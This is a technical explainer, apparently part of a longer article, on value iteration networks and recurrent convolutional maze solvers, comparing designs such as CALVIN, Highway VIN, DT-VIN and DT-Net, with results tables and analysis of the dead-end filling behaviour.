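| 25,000 | 5.3 | 2.5 | 0.9 |
| 100,000 | 2.6 | 2.6 | 1.0 |

The lead is much larger with 10,000 mazes than with 100,000 for the first two kinds of movement. In the driving task, it is slightly smaller with less data, though differences of half a point are too small to mean much.

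### Unnecessary, or just hard to train?

These results may mean that a network doesn't need the structure of value iteration to find paths, and Lee and colleagues lean towards this view in their conclusion. But some of their results suggest instead that the structure is just hard to train. Raising the learning rate (the size of each weight adjustment) from 0.001 to 0.005 cut the value iteration network's score for four-direction moves from 92.0 to 38.1 per cent.

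They also built a variant called Hyper-VIN, in which another network reads the map and produces a separate kernel for each cell. Kernels next to walls can therefore differ from the others, so the network can compute exact value iteration on the real maze. Over seven training runs, Hyper-VIN found shortest paths from an average of 75.1 per cent of cells, with a standard deviation of 11.4 points. Exact value iteration with 20 rounds reached 94.2 per cent, so training did not find the weights that would have matched it.

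Nie and colleagues made the learning problem much easier. In their Capability Iteration Network, the repeated part applies the Bellman backup exactly, and the reward map is fixed, with +10 at the goal and −0.5 everywhere else. The only learned part is a small classifier that predicts from a 3-by-3 patch of the map where each move from the patch's centre will end. They trained it on the steps of an agent moving at random, without any examples of good routes.

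The table shows how often each network found a shortest path.

| Map size | Value iteration network | Gated network | Capability Iteration Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 99.9% |
| 15×15 | 89.1% | 97.6% | 99.7% |
| 28×28 | 80.9% | 96.3% | 99.5% |
| 45×45 | 63.3% | 92.3% | 99.0% |

This comparison is unfair because Nie and colleagues showed their classifier directly what each move does and gave it the reward map, while the other networks had to learn everything from demonstrations. It still shows that the backup doesn't hurt performance when the moves and rewards are right.

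Ishida and Henriques provide a closer comparison because they trained their network, CALVIN, on the same demonstrations as the networks they compared it with. CALVIN splits each move into a motion kernel, which is the same at every cell, and an availability A(s, a) between 0 and 1, which a network predicts for each move at each cell.

Q(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · A(s, a) · Σ P(s′ − s | a) · V(s′)

Here, P is the motion kernel and the sum runs over the neighbouring cells. If A is 0 for the move from S into the wall, no value crosses the wall, however high the values on the far side are, and the move receives only a learned penalty for failure. CALVIN also has a "done" action that ends the episode at the goal, so the traveller cannot collect the reward twice.

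They tested the networks on 15-by-15 mazes in which the traveller could move in eight directions and had to signal its arrival. Over three runs, CALVIN succeeded 99.0 per cent of the time, the gated network 91.3 per cent, and the value iteration network 75.6 per cent (with a standard deviation of 20.6 points). Their maze-generating algorithm leaves exactly one path between any two cells, so the legal way around a thin wall can be very long. This may partly explain why the value iteration network did much worse here than in the tests by Lee and colleagues.

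The gap widened when the traveller had an orientation and had to turn. CALVIN then succeeded 90.0 per cent of the time, against 14.5 per cent for the gated network and 11.0 per cent for the value iteration network. However, CALVIN's training included extra terms that pushed its motion kernel and availabilities toward what the demonstrations showed, so the structure of the backup may not explain all of its advantage.

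These results make it hard to argue that value iteration is useless inside a network. The LSTM beat the 2016 design, which used a fixed kernel and penalized moves into walls without ruling them out. It lost to both designs in which the map determines the possible moves. The LSTM is still a better choice than the 2016 design for anyone who only wants good paths, but we can infer little about value iteration itself from its success.

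### Training on the settled values

The long chain of iterations may also cause some of the training trouble. Backpropagation has to go back through all K iterations, which requires storing every intermediate value map. Zhao, Xu and Wong (2022), in *Scaling up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation*, avoid this by relying on the fact that value iteration converges to a fixed point.

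Suppose a value v starts at zero and each iteration replaces it with r + 0.9v. It settles at 10r, so a small increase in r raises the settled value by ten times as much. Backpropagation through 20 iterations gives a factor of about 8.8, because v has not quite settled. *Implicit differentiation* gets the factor of 10 directly from the equation v = r + 0.9v, which holds at the fixed point. For a whole value map, this method requires solving a system of linear equations, but the amount of computation doesn't depend on how many iterations came before. The method requires the values to have settled, and Zhao and colleagues found that with only about ten iterations it did worse than ordinary training.

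They compared the two training methods on four tasks, averaging over five random seeds and over iteration counts of 30, 50 and 80. Two tasks involved planning for a robot arm on a map of its joint angles. In the third, the network had to build its map from images of the arm's surroundings, and in the fourth, from images of a maze. The gated network was a modified version with a simpler gate.

| Task | Value iteration network, ordinary | Value iteration network, implicit | Gated, ordinary | Gated, implicit |
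|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arm, 18×18 map | 89.7% | 80.5% | 79.7% | 97.3% |
| Arm, 36×36 map | 74.8% | 56.3% | 70.6% | 93.6% |
| Arm, from images | 81.0% | 77.2% | 70.2% | 92.6% |
| Maze, from images | 66.1% | 62.5% | 81.8% | 98.9% |

Implicit differentiation improved the gated network by at least 17 points on every task, but the value iteration network's average fell on all four. If the long chain of iterations were the main obstacle for the value iteration network, removing it should have helped. The change would leave in place a fixed kernel that cannot represent walls, which fits the results of Ishida and Henriques. The ordinary gated network also did worse than the ordinary value iteration network on three of the four tasks, and its results varied widely between runs, so gates don't always make training easy.

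Zhao and colleagues also found that the value iteration network's maps settled quickly and changed little with further iterations. Value iteration would behave like this too, but so would any recurrent network with a stable end state.

A more direct approach is to train a network on the steps of value iteration before using it to plan, as Deac and colleagues did in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoners are Implicit Planners* (2021). Zhao and colleagues list this paper among the extensions of the value iteration network. Because the training targets are exact values, the network's designers can measure how far it departs from the algorithm, which is difficult with a network trained only on correct moves.

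## How far can value travel, and what stops it?

Value has a top speed in a value iteration network. The kernel covers a small square of cells, so in one iteration a number can only affect the cells within that square. A kernel F cells wide reaches (F − 1)/2 cells to each side of its centre. To carry information over L steps, the iteration count K must therefore satisfy

K ≥ 2L / (F − 1)

With the usual 3-by-3 kernel, the network therefore needs at least one iteration for every step of the route. Tamar and colleagues noted in 2016 that with fewer iterations than this, the choice of move cannot take the goal's location into account. The limit is slightly looser in their design because the network that produces the reward image has two 3-by-3 layers, so the goal can affect the rewards of cells two steps away before the first iteration.

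L is the length of the route only if value spreads only through open cells. On a 25-by-25 map, 24 iterations can carry a signal from the goal straight through the walls to every cell. That signal may indicate the direction of the goal, but not which corridor leads there. Correct values pass only between connected cells, and in a maze the route can be much longer than the map is wide. A corridor that winds back and forth across a 100-by-100 map, with one-cell walls between its rows, is about 5,000 cells long.

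A network that stored many numbers at each cell could in principle gather the whole map at the traveller's position and solve the maze there. The value iteration network passes on only one number per cell, which makes this nearly impossible.

### When the iterations run out

Suppose the goal is 30 steps away, K is 10, and no value leaks through walls. Moving the goal to any other distant cell would leave the action values at the traveller's cell unchanged, so the network would choose the same move. It can only learn which moves usually work given the nearby walls, such as avoiding a short dead end that doesn't contain the goal.

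Good guesses can bring the traveller close enough to the goal to follow the values, but bad ones can trap it in a loop. The network has no memory, so its output depends only on the map, the goal and the traveller's position. If the traveller always takes the most probable move, it will repeat the same loop forever once it returns to a cell.

In Lee and colleagues' 15-by-15 mazes, a value iteration network with 3-by-3 kernels scored 55.6 per cent with five iterations, 79.0 with ten and 91.3 with 15. The network may have reached 55.6 per cent without much guessing. By their count, five iterations let each cell draw on a patch 13 cells wide, and for about 46 per cent of random start and goal pairs on a 15-by-15 grid, the goal is within that range of the start. Many of the mazes were also fairly open, since the chance of deleting each wall varied from maze to maze between 0 and 1.

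### When the numbers get too small

Even with enough iterations, the value that arrives may be too small to use. With a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount factor of 0.9, a cell 1,800 steps away has a value of 0.9 to the power 1,799, or about 10⁻⁸². The smallest positive number that the common 32-bit format can hold is about 10⁻⁴⁵, and values fall to that level after about 980 steps. Beyond that, they either round to zero or stop shrinking, depending on the hardware. Neighbouring cells then hold the same number, so the traveller can't use their values to choose a direction.

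With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward of 1 shrinks to about 10⁻⁸ over 1,800 steps, which a 32-bit floating-point number can easily represent. But rounding can erase a value this small when it is combined with other rewards. If the last step earns 1 and every earlier step earns −0.01, the value of a cell d steps away is −1 + 2 × 0.99^(d−1). At 1,800 steps, neighbouring cells should differ by about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, but 32-bit numbers just above −1 are about 6 × 10⁻⁸ apart, so the difference is lost. This case is realistic because the reward maps that Tamar and colleagues plotted were slightly negative on open ground.

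In practice, problems can start much sooner. *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* (2026) describes an agent that calculates values from a table of expected future visits to each place. In its largest maze, with more than 150 cells to cover, the goal's contribution shrank to about 0.0005, and the agent hadn't reached the goal after 20,000 steps. A computer can easily store a number that small, so presumably the agent failed because the differences in value between neighbouring cells were smaller than the errors in the table.

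### When training fails

A larger K lets value travel farther, but it also makes the network deeper and harder to train. Backpropagation carries the error signal back through the iterations one at a time, and each iteration multiplies it by some factor. If the factor averages 0.9, only about 2 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the signal is left after 300 iterations, which is known as the *vanishing gradient* problem. If the factor averages 1.1, the signal grows to more than a trillion times its original size.

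In a value iteration network, these factors come from the kernel weights. With the hand-written kernels, a small change in the goal's reward changes the first value to reach a cell d steps away by 0.9^(d−1) times as much. Training uses this response to adjust the reward network, so the training signal fades with distance along with the value.

Taking the maximum over actions causes another difficulty, because the error signal passes only through the winning action, the one with the highest value. In *Highway Value Iteration Networks*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) measured how much the winning action varied across the layers of trained networks. On 25-by-25 mazes, their index of this variety was 0.63 for a 60-layer value iteration network and 0.00 for a 300-layer one, where the same action nearly always won.

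Their own network, Highway VIN (VIN stands for value iteration network), groups its layers into blocks. Each block begins with an ordinary backup. In the following layers, each cell takes the value of a randomly chosen action instead of the best one, so training signals also reach actions that are not the best. A filter replaces any value lower than the ordinary backup's with the backup's value. The block then outputs a weighted average of all its layers' results, so the error signal can bypass most of them. After training, the network always uses the best action.

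The table gives success rates on 25-by-25 mazes in which the traveller drives forward or turns, with each turn counting as a step.

| Network | Layers | Routes of 1–60 steps | 60–130 steps | 130–230 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration network | 30 | 98.8% | 49.3% | 3.0% |
| Value iteration network | 60 | 96.5% | 48.3% | 7.9% |
| Value iteration network | 300 | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |
| Gated network | 300 | 95.4% | 6.3% | 0.02% |
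| Highway VIN | 60 | 97.9% | 77.0% | 20.7% |
| Highway VIN | 300 | 98.7% | 92.3% | 90.1% |

The 300-layer value iteration network failed even on short routes that a 30-layer one handled well, so training must have failed, not reach. The gated network trained well at 300 layers but solved almost none of the long routes, so extra layers help only if the network learns to use them for longer routes. Wang, Li and colleagues suggest that the gated network has too little planning structure built in and learns patterns that suit short routes.

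They also tried adding ordinary shortcuts to the value iteration network, without the random actions or the filter. At 60 layers, this version solved 17.5 per cent of the longest routes, more than double the plain network's rate, but at 300 layers it failed completely.

### Dynamic Transition VIN

Yuhui Wang, first author on the Highway VIN paper, also led the work on the 5,000-layer network, called Dynamic Transition VIN (DT-VIN). The paper first appeared in 2024, and a version published in 2025 added tests on continuous control and lunar rover navigation. DT-VIN differs from the 2016 design in its kernels and its training loss.

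Like Hyper-VIN, DT-VIN computes a separate set of kernels for every cell. A single convolutional layer takes the 3-by-3 patch of map around the cell and outputs nine scores for each of four latent actions. It uses 324 weights, compared with 36 for a fixed set of four kernels.

To keep training stable, the kernels need positive weights that sum to one. A *softmax* produces them by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the total. If the intended neighbour has a score of 10 and the other cells have 0, the neighbour gets 99.96 per cent of the weight. When a wall blocks the move, the weight has to go elsewhere. It could go to the centre cell, as if the traveller had bumped into the wall and stayed put. A little value can still leak through walls because no weight is exactly zero.

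The third change is to the training loss. Ordinary training compares only the last layer's choice of move with the correct one. DT-VIN's *adaptive highway loss* also makes this comparison at intermediate layers, but only at those deep enough for value to have arrived. For a route of length l in a network with N layers, it averages the error over

n = 10, 20, 30, …, N, where n ≥ l

If the route has 37 steps and the network has 600 layers, the loss applies at layers 40, 50, 60 and so on up to 600. The error signal from layer 40 goes back through only 40 layers, so it fades much less than the signal from layer 600.

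The route length is known during training because each example comes with a shortest path. After training, the last layer alone chooses the move, so the length isn't needed. Wang and colleagues list the need for route lengths as a limitation and suggest that a network learning from reward could estimate them during training.

The update in the 2024 paper also has no discount factor, which avoids the problem of tiny numbers. On the ring of eight cells, removing the discount made all values equal, but there the episode ended at the goal. Suppose instead that the traveller can stay on the goal and collect a reward of 1 on every move, with no other rewards. After N iterations, a cell d steps away has value N − d + 1. With 5,000 iterations, cells 1,799 and 1,800 steps away have values 3,202 and 3,201, which are easy to tell apart. The design allows this, though the trained weights need not work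 this way.

### Results with 5,000 layers

Wang and colleagues used 25,000 training mazes and 5,000 test mazes of each size, and allowed moves in four directions. A run counted as a success if the traveller reached the goal within m² moves on an m-by-m map. The table shows success rates by route length, with each network at its best tested depth.

| Network | 35×35, 1–100 steps | 35×35, 100–200 | 35×35, 200–300 | 100×100, 1–600 steps | 100×100, 600–1,200 | 100×100, 1,200–1,800 |
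|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value iteration network | 68.4% | 0% | 0% | 45.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Gated network | 95.7% | 0.4% | 0% | 75.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Highway VIN | 90.7% | 65.5% | 54.4% | 69.1% | 0% | 0% |
| DT-VIN | 100% | 99.99% | 99.8% | 99.98% | 99.6% | 88.7% |

On the 35-by-35 mazes, the original network's success rate fell to zero once routes exceeded 60 steps. On the 100-by-100 mazes, the paper's text gives a success rate below 40 per cent even for routes of up to 100 steps. This is hard to reconcile with the table, which gives 45.1 per cent for routes of up to 600 steps.

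DT-VIN's success rate of 88.7 per cent on the longest routes, which take about 1,500 moves, is impressive. If any wrong move meant failure, that rate would allow only about one error in 12,000 moves. DT-VIN's paths were also nearly always the shortest, whereas Highway VIN often reached the goal by a longer route.

The comparison on the largest mazes is less fair. DT-VIN used 5,000 layers there, but the gated network ran out of memory beyond 600, and the other two also did best at 600. With 3-by-3 kernels, 600 layers can't carry value along a route of 1,200 steps, so the zeros in the last column may just reflect the speed limit. The 35-by-35 results are better evidence for the design, because every network could have up to 600 layers and no route exceeded 300 steps.

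Wang and colleagues also removed parts of a 600-layer DT-VIN on the 35-by-35 mazes. Performance fell significantly with a fixed kernel, but this version kept the adaptive highway loss, which they say harms a network whose latent problem is too simple. Performance also fell when they removed that loss, and fell even further when they applied it at every layer regardless of route length. An early layer lacks the information to find the way to a distant goal, so training it to do so may interfere with passing value along.

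Shallower versions of DT-VIN failed on long routes. On 200-step routes, a network with 300 layers did much better than one with 100, and on 300-step routes, the 600-layer network did much better than shallower ones.

Training very deep networks takes a lot of memory, though. With 600 layers on 35-by-35 mazes, DT-VIN used 53.3 gigabytes of graphics memory during training, compared with 4.2 for the original design and 182 for the gated network.

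### Covering distance with fewer iterations

Wider kernels let value spread farther in each iteration, but the original value iteration network, unlike the gated one, did worse with very wide kernels. One likely reason is that an 11-by-11 kernel can carry value across several walls in a single step. To use it correctly, the network would have to work out which of the 121 cells in the square are reachable from the centre.

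Another approach is to spread value on a coarse map first. In the two-level network of Tamar and colleagues, each iteration on the half-size map moves value twice as far. The network enlarges the resulting value map to full size and feeds it to the ordinary iterations as an extra input. Those iterations start with values that roughly increase toward the goal and only have to correct them locally.

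On 28-by-28 maps, this version succeeded slightly more often than the one-level network, with fewer than half the iterations. Its successful paths exceeded the shortest length by an average of 0.037, compared with 0.086 for the one-level network. On the smaller maps, it succeeded slightly less often. These maps all had scattered obstacles. In a maze with corridors and walls one cell wide, a 2-by-2 block usually contains both, so halving the resolution for the coarse level could easily close a passage or open a wall.

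The agent in *Hierarchical Active Inference using Successor Representations* avoided small values by aiming for nearer targets. It divided the maze into regions and gave each crossing between them its own temporary value map, which was steep because the target was close. On the maze where the agent without regions ran out of time, this version reached the goal in six planning decisions. (A planning decision here covers many steps, so the two counts aren't directly comparable.)

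A computation can also run until the front arrives. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) uses a spreading front in which a cell that has just fired cannot immediately fire again, so the front keeps moving outward. The paper uses maze data only to choose where the front starts and how to break ties between equally short paths. The same rule found a shortest path in every loop-free maze tested, up to 240 cells on a side. Its running time grows with the distance to the goal, but its settings don't depend on the size of the maze. A front that only marks cells as reached has no value to shrink, so it also avoids the numerical limit. The rule was written by hand, so it doesn't show that training would find one like it.

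One recent successor addresses uncertainty rather than distance. *Information-Based Value Iteration Networks for Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Chen et al., 2026) describes a network for agents with incomplete information about their surroundings. The network's maps highlight informative places as well as rewarding ones.

### Other mechanisms have the same speed limit

DT-VIN needs more layers for longer routes. This would happen if value spread from the goal one cell per iteration, but it would also happen in any computation that passes information only between neighbouring cells. For example, a search that starts from the traveller needs just as many iterations, and the information it passes need not be a value.

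*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) describes a recurrent network trained on Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The network extends its plan one square per convolution, working forward from a box and backward from a target until the two parts meet. It usually finds the shorter of two paths, which might suggest that it compares their lengths.

To test this, the researchers started the network with two partly completed paths, one 13 squares long and the other 7, with two squares missing from each. The network chose the longer path because that path's activations were stronger. When the longer path was missing three squares and the shorter one two, it chose the shorter. The network seems to choose whichever plan it can complete first, which is usually the shorter path because it takes fewer convolutions.

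For a route of length l, DT-VIN's training loss rewards correct moves from about layer l onward. This encourages the network to solve nearby problems in early layers and distant ones in later layers, so some of the link between depth and distance may come from the loss.

Depth can also help with distance in networks that don't pass signals across a map. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (2025) compares critics with 4 and 64 layers. A critic is a network that scores how promising an action is for reaching a goal. In a maze, the 4-layer critic gave high scores to places close to the goal in a straight line, even with a wall in between. The 64-layer critic's scores followed the open path around the wall. Its layers don't pass value between neighbouring cells, so the improvement must come from a better representation of the maze rather than from value travelling further.

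## What do convolutional maze solvers learn when value iteration is not built in?

The networks in this section are ordinary recurrent convolutional networks with no built-in reward map, value map or maximum over moves. Researchers trained them on mazes with finished solutions, without specifying how to solve them. Training could in principle turn each repeat of such a network into a Bellman backup. The best-studied of these networks, DT-Net, seems to work mostly by ruling out dead ends rather than by spreading value from the goal.

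### Painting the path

Schwarzschild, Gupta and colleagues introduced the task in *The Uncanny Similarity of Recurrence and Depth* (2021). The input is a picture of a maze with black walls, white open squares, a green start and a red end. The network has to mark every square on the path from start to end, and an answer counts as correct only if every square is right.

A program carves each maze by depth-first search. It starts at one cell, opens the wall to a random unvisited neighbour, moves there and repeats, backing up when no unvisited neighbour is left. This produces a *loop-free maze*, a tree of cells with exactly one path between any two. A 9-by-9 picture has 25 cells and 24 passages between them. Each cell and each passage takes up one square, so 49 of the 81 squares are open.

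The correct output is a marked path rather than a move, so swapping the start and goal would not change it. A network can therefore solve the task without treating the goal differently from the start. If it spread value from the goal, it would still have to trace the route from the start and mark it.

Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021), in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?*, asked whether a network trained on small mazes could solve larger ones by running for longer. Their network repeats a block of four convolutional layers. They trained it on 50,000 9-by-9 mazes with 20 iterations, and it solved about half of the 13-by-13 mazes. Running it for five more iterations raised this to more than 70 per cent. An ordinary network with different weights in each layer has no block to repeat, so it can't use extra time in this way.

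Running the network for too many iterations could spoil the answer, though. In one example plotted by Schwarzschild and colleagues, the output matched the correct path at the seventh iteration, but a few squares had flipped by the ninth. *End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) calls this problem *overthinking* and makes two changes to prevent it.

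*Input recall* feeds the maze image back into the block at every iteration, so the network always has the wall positions, however much its internal state drifts.

*Progressive loss* trains the network to improve on whatever state it has reached. The training program runs the block for a random number of iterations, then runs it again from the resulting state for another random number, up to a total of 30. It adjusts the weights using only the error signal from the second run. Because the number of earlier iterations varies, the network can't rely on a step that makes sense only at a particular iteration. For mazes, this loss worked best when it made up 1 per cent of the weighting in the total loss, with the other 99 per cent given to the loss from an ordinary run of 30 iterations.

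On 59-by-59 mazes, networks with both recall and progressive loss solved 97 per cent on average. Without progressive loss they solved 83 per cent, and without recall they failed. Bansal and colleagues also ran the network for 2,000 iterations on 100 mazes of 201 by 201 squares, and it solved 74 of them. In 20 of the other 26, it got one pixel wrong out of 166,464.

Convolutions limit how fast a signal can travel here too. Each iteration has five layers, counting the one that takes the maze as input again, so a signal can travel at most five pixels per iteration. Each maze square is about two pixels wide in the images, so this is about two and a half squares. In 30 iterations, a signal could pass through all 49 open squares of a training maze. That is enough for several methods, including one that starts at the goal.

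### Dead-end filling

*Dead-end filling* solves a maze by repeatedly deleting cells that have only one open neighbour, except the start and the goal. In *Understanding mesa optimization using toy models*, Ivanitskiy, Spies and colleagues say that a recurrent convolutional network trained on maze pictures seems to use this rule, which they call back-filling.

Suppose a wall replaces b2 on the ring of eight cells. Then b1 has only S as an open neighbour and b3 has only b4, so the first round deletes both. This leaves b4 with only G, so the second round deletes it. The remaining cells, S, a1, a2 and G, form the path.

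The deletion moved from b3 to b4, toward the goal, which is the opposite of the direction value would have moved. It also left no numbers, so the result doesn't record how far a1 is from G.

Value iteration takes more rounds on longer routes, but dead-end filling needs only enough rounds to delete the deepest side branch. In a corridor without branches, dead-end filling needs no rounds, however long the corridor is.

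The rule suits a convolutional network because each cell only has to count its open neighbours. It also suits a *cellular automaton*, a grid of cells that all update by the same local rule. *Maze Solving with a 2D Cellular Automaton* (Varga, 2012) demonstrates one in which dead ends and side branches disappear until one path remains.

Plots of a trained network's output after each iteration suggest a slightly richer version. Dead ends get a negative mark, and the start and goal get a positive one. The marks spread along the corridors and stop at each junction until all but one of its branches are filled. The junction then becomes negative if only negative marks have arrived, and positive otherwise. In this version, the same signal spreads from both the goal and the start, and it doesn't encode distance. The evidence is only visual, and the output shows little of what the network's 128 internal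 channels contain.

### Making the same mistakes

On a loop-free maze, every correct method marks the same path, so accuracy alone can't show which method a network learned. Testing on a maze with a loop can distinguish dead-end filling from value iteration.

On the complete ring, each of the eight cells has two open neighbours, so dead-end filling deletes nothing and leaves both routes in place. Value iteration picks the three-step route.

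In *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks*, Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran and colleagues (2024) tested DT-Net, their name for the best maze solver from Bansal and colleagues, on mazes with loops. They first confirmed that it could handle large mazes without loops. With 3,000 iterations, it solved all 100 test mazes at every size from 9 by 9 to 99 by 99.

DT-Net's accuracy collapsed as more walls were opened at random, and running it for more than 30 iterations made no difference.

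The accuracy of exact dead-end filling would also drop sharply. A 9-by-9 maze has 16 closed walls between neighbouring cells, and opening any one of them creates a loop. Each square in a loop keeps at least two open neighbours, so dead-end filling can't delete it. If each wall opens with probability 0.1, about 19 per cent of the mazes stay loop-free, and dead-end filling solves only those. At a probability of 0.2, it solves about 3 per cent.

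Knutson and colleagues programmed dead-end filling and compared its output with DT-Net's on 143,000 mazes that varied in size and number of loops. The outputs matched on 98.8 per cent of the mazes. When dead-end filling left a loop in its answer, DT-Net nearly always left the same loop.

These shared mistakes are much better evidence than the shared successes, because any good solver would agree with dead-end filling on the loop-free mazes. A solver that compared route lengths, even badly, would be unlikely to mark both sides of a loop. If DT-Net had spread value from the goal and then followed it from the start, it should have marked only one route. This is strong evidence that DT-Net does not use value iteration, at least to produce its answers.

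### Moving the start

The near-perfect agreement holds for mazes where the start is a dead end, as it was in every training maze. Knutson and colleagues also tested loop-free mazes where the start could be any cell. Dead-end filling still works on these mazes because it never fills the start, but DT-Net's accuracy on 9-by-9 mazes fell from 1.00 to 0.72.

Some of those random starts must still have been dead ends, which DT-Net handles perfectly, so its accuracy on the rest was presumably below 0.72. Accuracy also fell steadily as the start had more open neighbours. The share of failures stayed about the same on larger mazes, and extra iterations didn't help.

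Knutson and colleagues found no clear pattern in the failures, though the mistakes were often at the start or right next to it. Some outputs were off by one or two pixels, while others were missing large pieces of the path.

A shortcut in the training data may explain part of this. In every training maze, the start has only one open neighbour, so that neighbour is always on the path. A network could learn to mark any open square next to the start, which would produce errors in mazes where the start has a second open neighbour. This would explain mistakes beside the start, but not missing pieces of the path far from it.

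The table compares exact dead-end filling with DT-Net and PI-Net, a related network that Anil and colleagues introduced in 2022.

| Test mazes | Dead-end filling | DT-Net | PI-Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9×9, no loops, dead-end start | always correct | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Up to 99×99, no loops, dead-end start | always correct | 1.00 | nearly perfect on smaller mazes, worse above 59×59 |
| 9×9, no loops, any start | always correct | 0.72 | 0.94 |
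| With loops | keeps every loop | keeps nearly the same squares | keeps parts of loops |

The result in the third row shows that 98.8 per cent agreement doesn't prove that DT-Net learned dead-end filling. The 143,000 mazes varied in size and number of loops but shared a feature that turned out to matter, so tests on those mazes alone would not have revealed how fragile the match was.

The comparison also covers only final answers, and two procedures can produce the same final picture while deleting different cells in a different order. Knutson and colleagues say that DT-Net "emulates" dead-end filling, and they reserve a stronger claim for a network whose intermediate steps match the algorithm's. They say that 2023 work by Schwarzschild and others provides some evidence of this stronger match.

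Experiments by Bansal and colleagues show that a network of this type can restore cells that have been ruled out, which plain dead-end filling can't do. They let the network solve one maze for 50 iterations, then replaced its internal state with the state from a different maze. Because of input recall, the network still received the first maze as input, and it went back to solving that one. Plain dead-end filling would have been stuck with whatever the other maze had ruled out.

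In another test, they moved the end of a solved maze two steps closer to the start, and the network corrected its answer within a few iterations. Dead-end filling would do this easily, because the leftover piece of path becomes a short dead end. Value iteration would have to change the value of every cell along the route, but the output path would barely change, so the quick correction doesn't show which method the network uses.

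### Why loop-free mazes favour the simpler rule

The training labels show the shortest path, which in a loop-free maze is the only path. No training example therefore penalises a network for failing to compare routes, and the rule "remove all dead ends" fits every label as well as "find the shortest path" does.

Dead-end filling is easier to carry out than a method based on value. It can work with a single mark per cell, and the path is what remains when the deletions stop. A value-based method has to store numbers that fall with distance from the goal, keep them accurate over long corridors, and then trace the best route in a separate step.

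Training may also favour dead-end filling because it is fast. The progressive loss scores the network after a random number of iterations, sometimes very few, so it favours methods that reach a usable answer early. Dead-end filling can delete short side branches everywhere in the maze at once, without waiting for a signal from the goal. But the progressive loss carries little weight in training, so speed is probably not the main reason the network learns this method.

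Knutson and colleagues suggest that such networks may learn the simplest algorithm that fits the training data. They describe the failure on loops as a possible case of *goal misgeneralisation*, in which a system learns an aim that matches the intended one during training but not elsewhere. The intended aim was to find a shortest path, but DT-Net seems to have learned to keep everything that isn't a dead end.

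### PI-Net

PI-Net is an *implicit network*. A solver looks for an internal state that the repeated layer leaves unchanged, and the network reads its answer from that state, so the number of iterations is not fixed. During training, Anil and colleagues started it from a random state half of the time so that it would reach the same answer from any starting state.

On mazes with loops, PI-Net's accuracy fell almost exactly as DT-Net's did, but its outputs rarely matched dead-end filling pixel for pixel. They usually looked similar, with some stretches of the loops missing. Knutson and colleagues conclude that PI-Net has also learned an approximation to dead-end filling, though a poorer one. However, PI-Net did much better than DT-Net when the start could have several neighbours. DT-Net therefore follows dead-end filling more closely on loops but departs from it further when the start varies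 in this way, so it is hard to say which network learned the algorithm better.

PI-Net's weaker results on large mazes may be due more to its solver than to its rule. With the solver's memory limit at 40, apparently the original setting, PI-Net failed on every 49-by-49 maze. Knutson and colleagues raised the limit to 1,000 for their tests, which improved accuracy but required far more memory.

### Training on mazes with loops

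If networks learn the simple rule because their training mazes have no loops, adding loops should make them less likely to learn it. Knutson and colleagues trained new copies of DT-Net on 9-by-9 mazes with different numbers of loops. They also trained FF-Net, an ordinary network with 30 separate layers, and IT-Net, a simpler implicit network they built because PI-Net's code was hard to adapt.

Overall accuracy rose sharply, especially for DT-Net, when the chance of opening each wall increased from 0 to 0.01. With 16 walls per maze, even this small chance puts a loop in about 15 per cent of the training mazes. The training set therefore included thousands of mazes where dead-end filling gives the wrong answer.

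Knutson and colleagues raise the possibility that the jump came from DT-Net switching to a different kind of algorithm that can handle loops, but they couldn't identify the algorithm. The retrained networks' errors were less consistent, and the networks got worse at solving mazes larger than those in training. The DT-Net trained without loops remained perfect on larger loop-free mazes.

Part of this decline may be due to the number of loops rather than the size of the maze. When each wall opens with probability 0.1, a 9-by-9 maze gets 1.6 extra openings on average, but a 29-by-29 maze gets about 20. Still, a network that had properly learned breadth-first search or value iteration should have handled both the extra loops and the larger size, given enough iterations. The retrained networks may just have learned heuristics that work on small mazes with a few loops.

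IT-Net complicates the explanation based on training data. When trained only on loop-free mazes, it solved mazes with loops better than the other networks did. In one plotted example, it returned a single valid path of length 11 where the shortest had length 8, while DT-Net kept the loops. A network trained on loop-free mazes can therefore learn dead-end filling but does not have to, and the architecture and training method also affect the outcome.

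### Correct answers from states that never settle

Bansal and colleagues found that the changes in their network's internal state shrank over successive iterations, and concluded that the network converges to a fixed point, as value iteration does. Knutson and colleagues ran DT-Net for 3,400 iterations on loop-free mazes and examined the last 400 states.

On 9-by-9 mazes, DT-Net's state settled at a single point in 15 of 100 cases and alternated between two points in 79. On 39-by-39 mazes it alternated between two points in all 100 cases, and at some other sizes it occasionally moved around two separate loops. DT-Net still solved these mazes. PI-Net's state always settled, but it made mistakes on 69-by-69 mazes.

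The network's internal state can keep changing while its answer stays the same, because the output layers reduce many internal numbers to one decision per pixel, and quite different states can produce the same output. Training rewards only the output, so it doesn't favor one of these states over another.

A common way to stop the network automatically is to halt it once its state barely changes from one iteration to the next. A network that jumps between two points would never meet that condition.

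Value iteration and dead-end filling both reach a state that stops changing, so the jumping doesn't help decide between them. It does show that DT-Net's full internal state is more than a record of either algorithm's progress, though some channels could hold a settled map of values or deletions while others keep changing.

### Cellular automata that solve mazes

A *neural cellular automaton* uses a small neural network as its update rule. *Pathfinding Neural Cellular Automata* (Earle, Togelius and colleagues, 2023) describes one in which a front spreads from the endpoints, but the researchers wrote its weights by hand.

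Their automaton sends out one flood from the source and another from the target. An open cell joins a flood one iteration after a neighbour does, and a counter records how long ago the first flood reached it. When the two floods meet, the automaton marks the meeting point as part of the path. It then extends the path towards both ends by adding any neighbour whose counter is exactly one higher, because the flood must have come from there.

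On the ring, with S as the source and G as the target, the floods meet on the short route after two iterations and would meet on the long route after three. The short route is chosen because the floods meet there first, without any comparison of values. One flood starts at G, so half of this computation is propagation from the goal. Using two floods halves the number of iterations needed to cover the distance.

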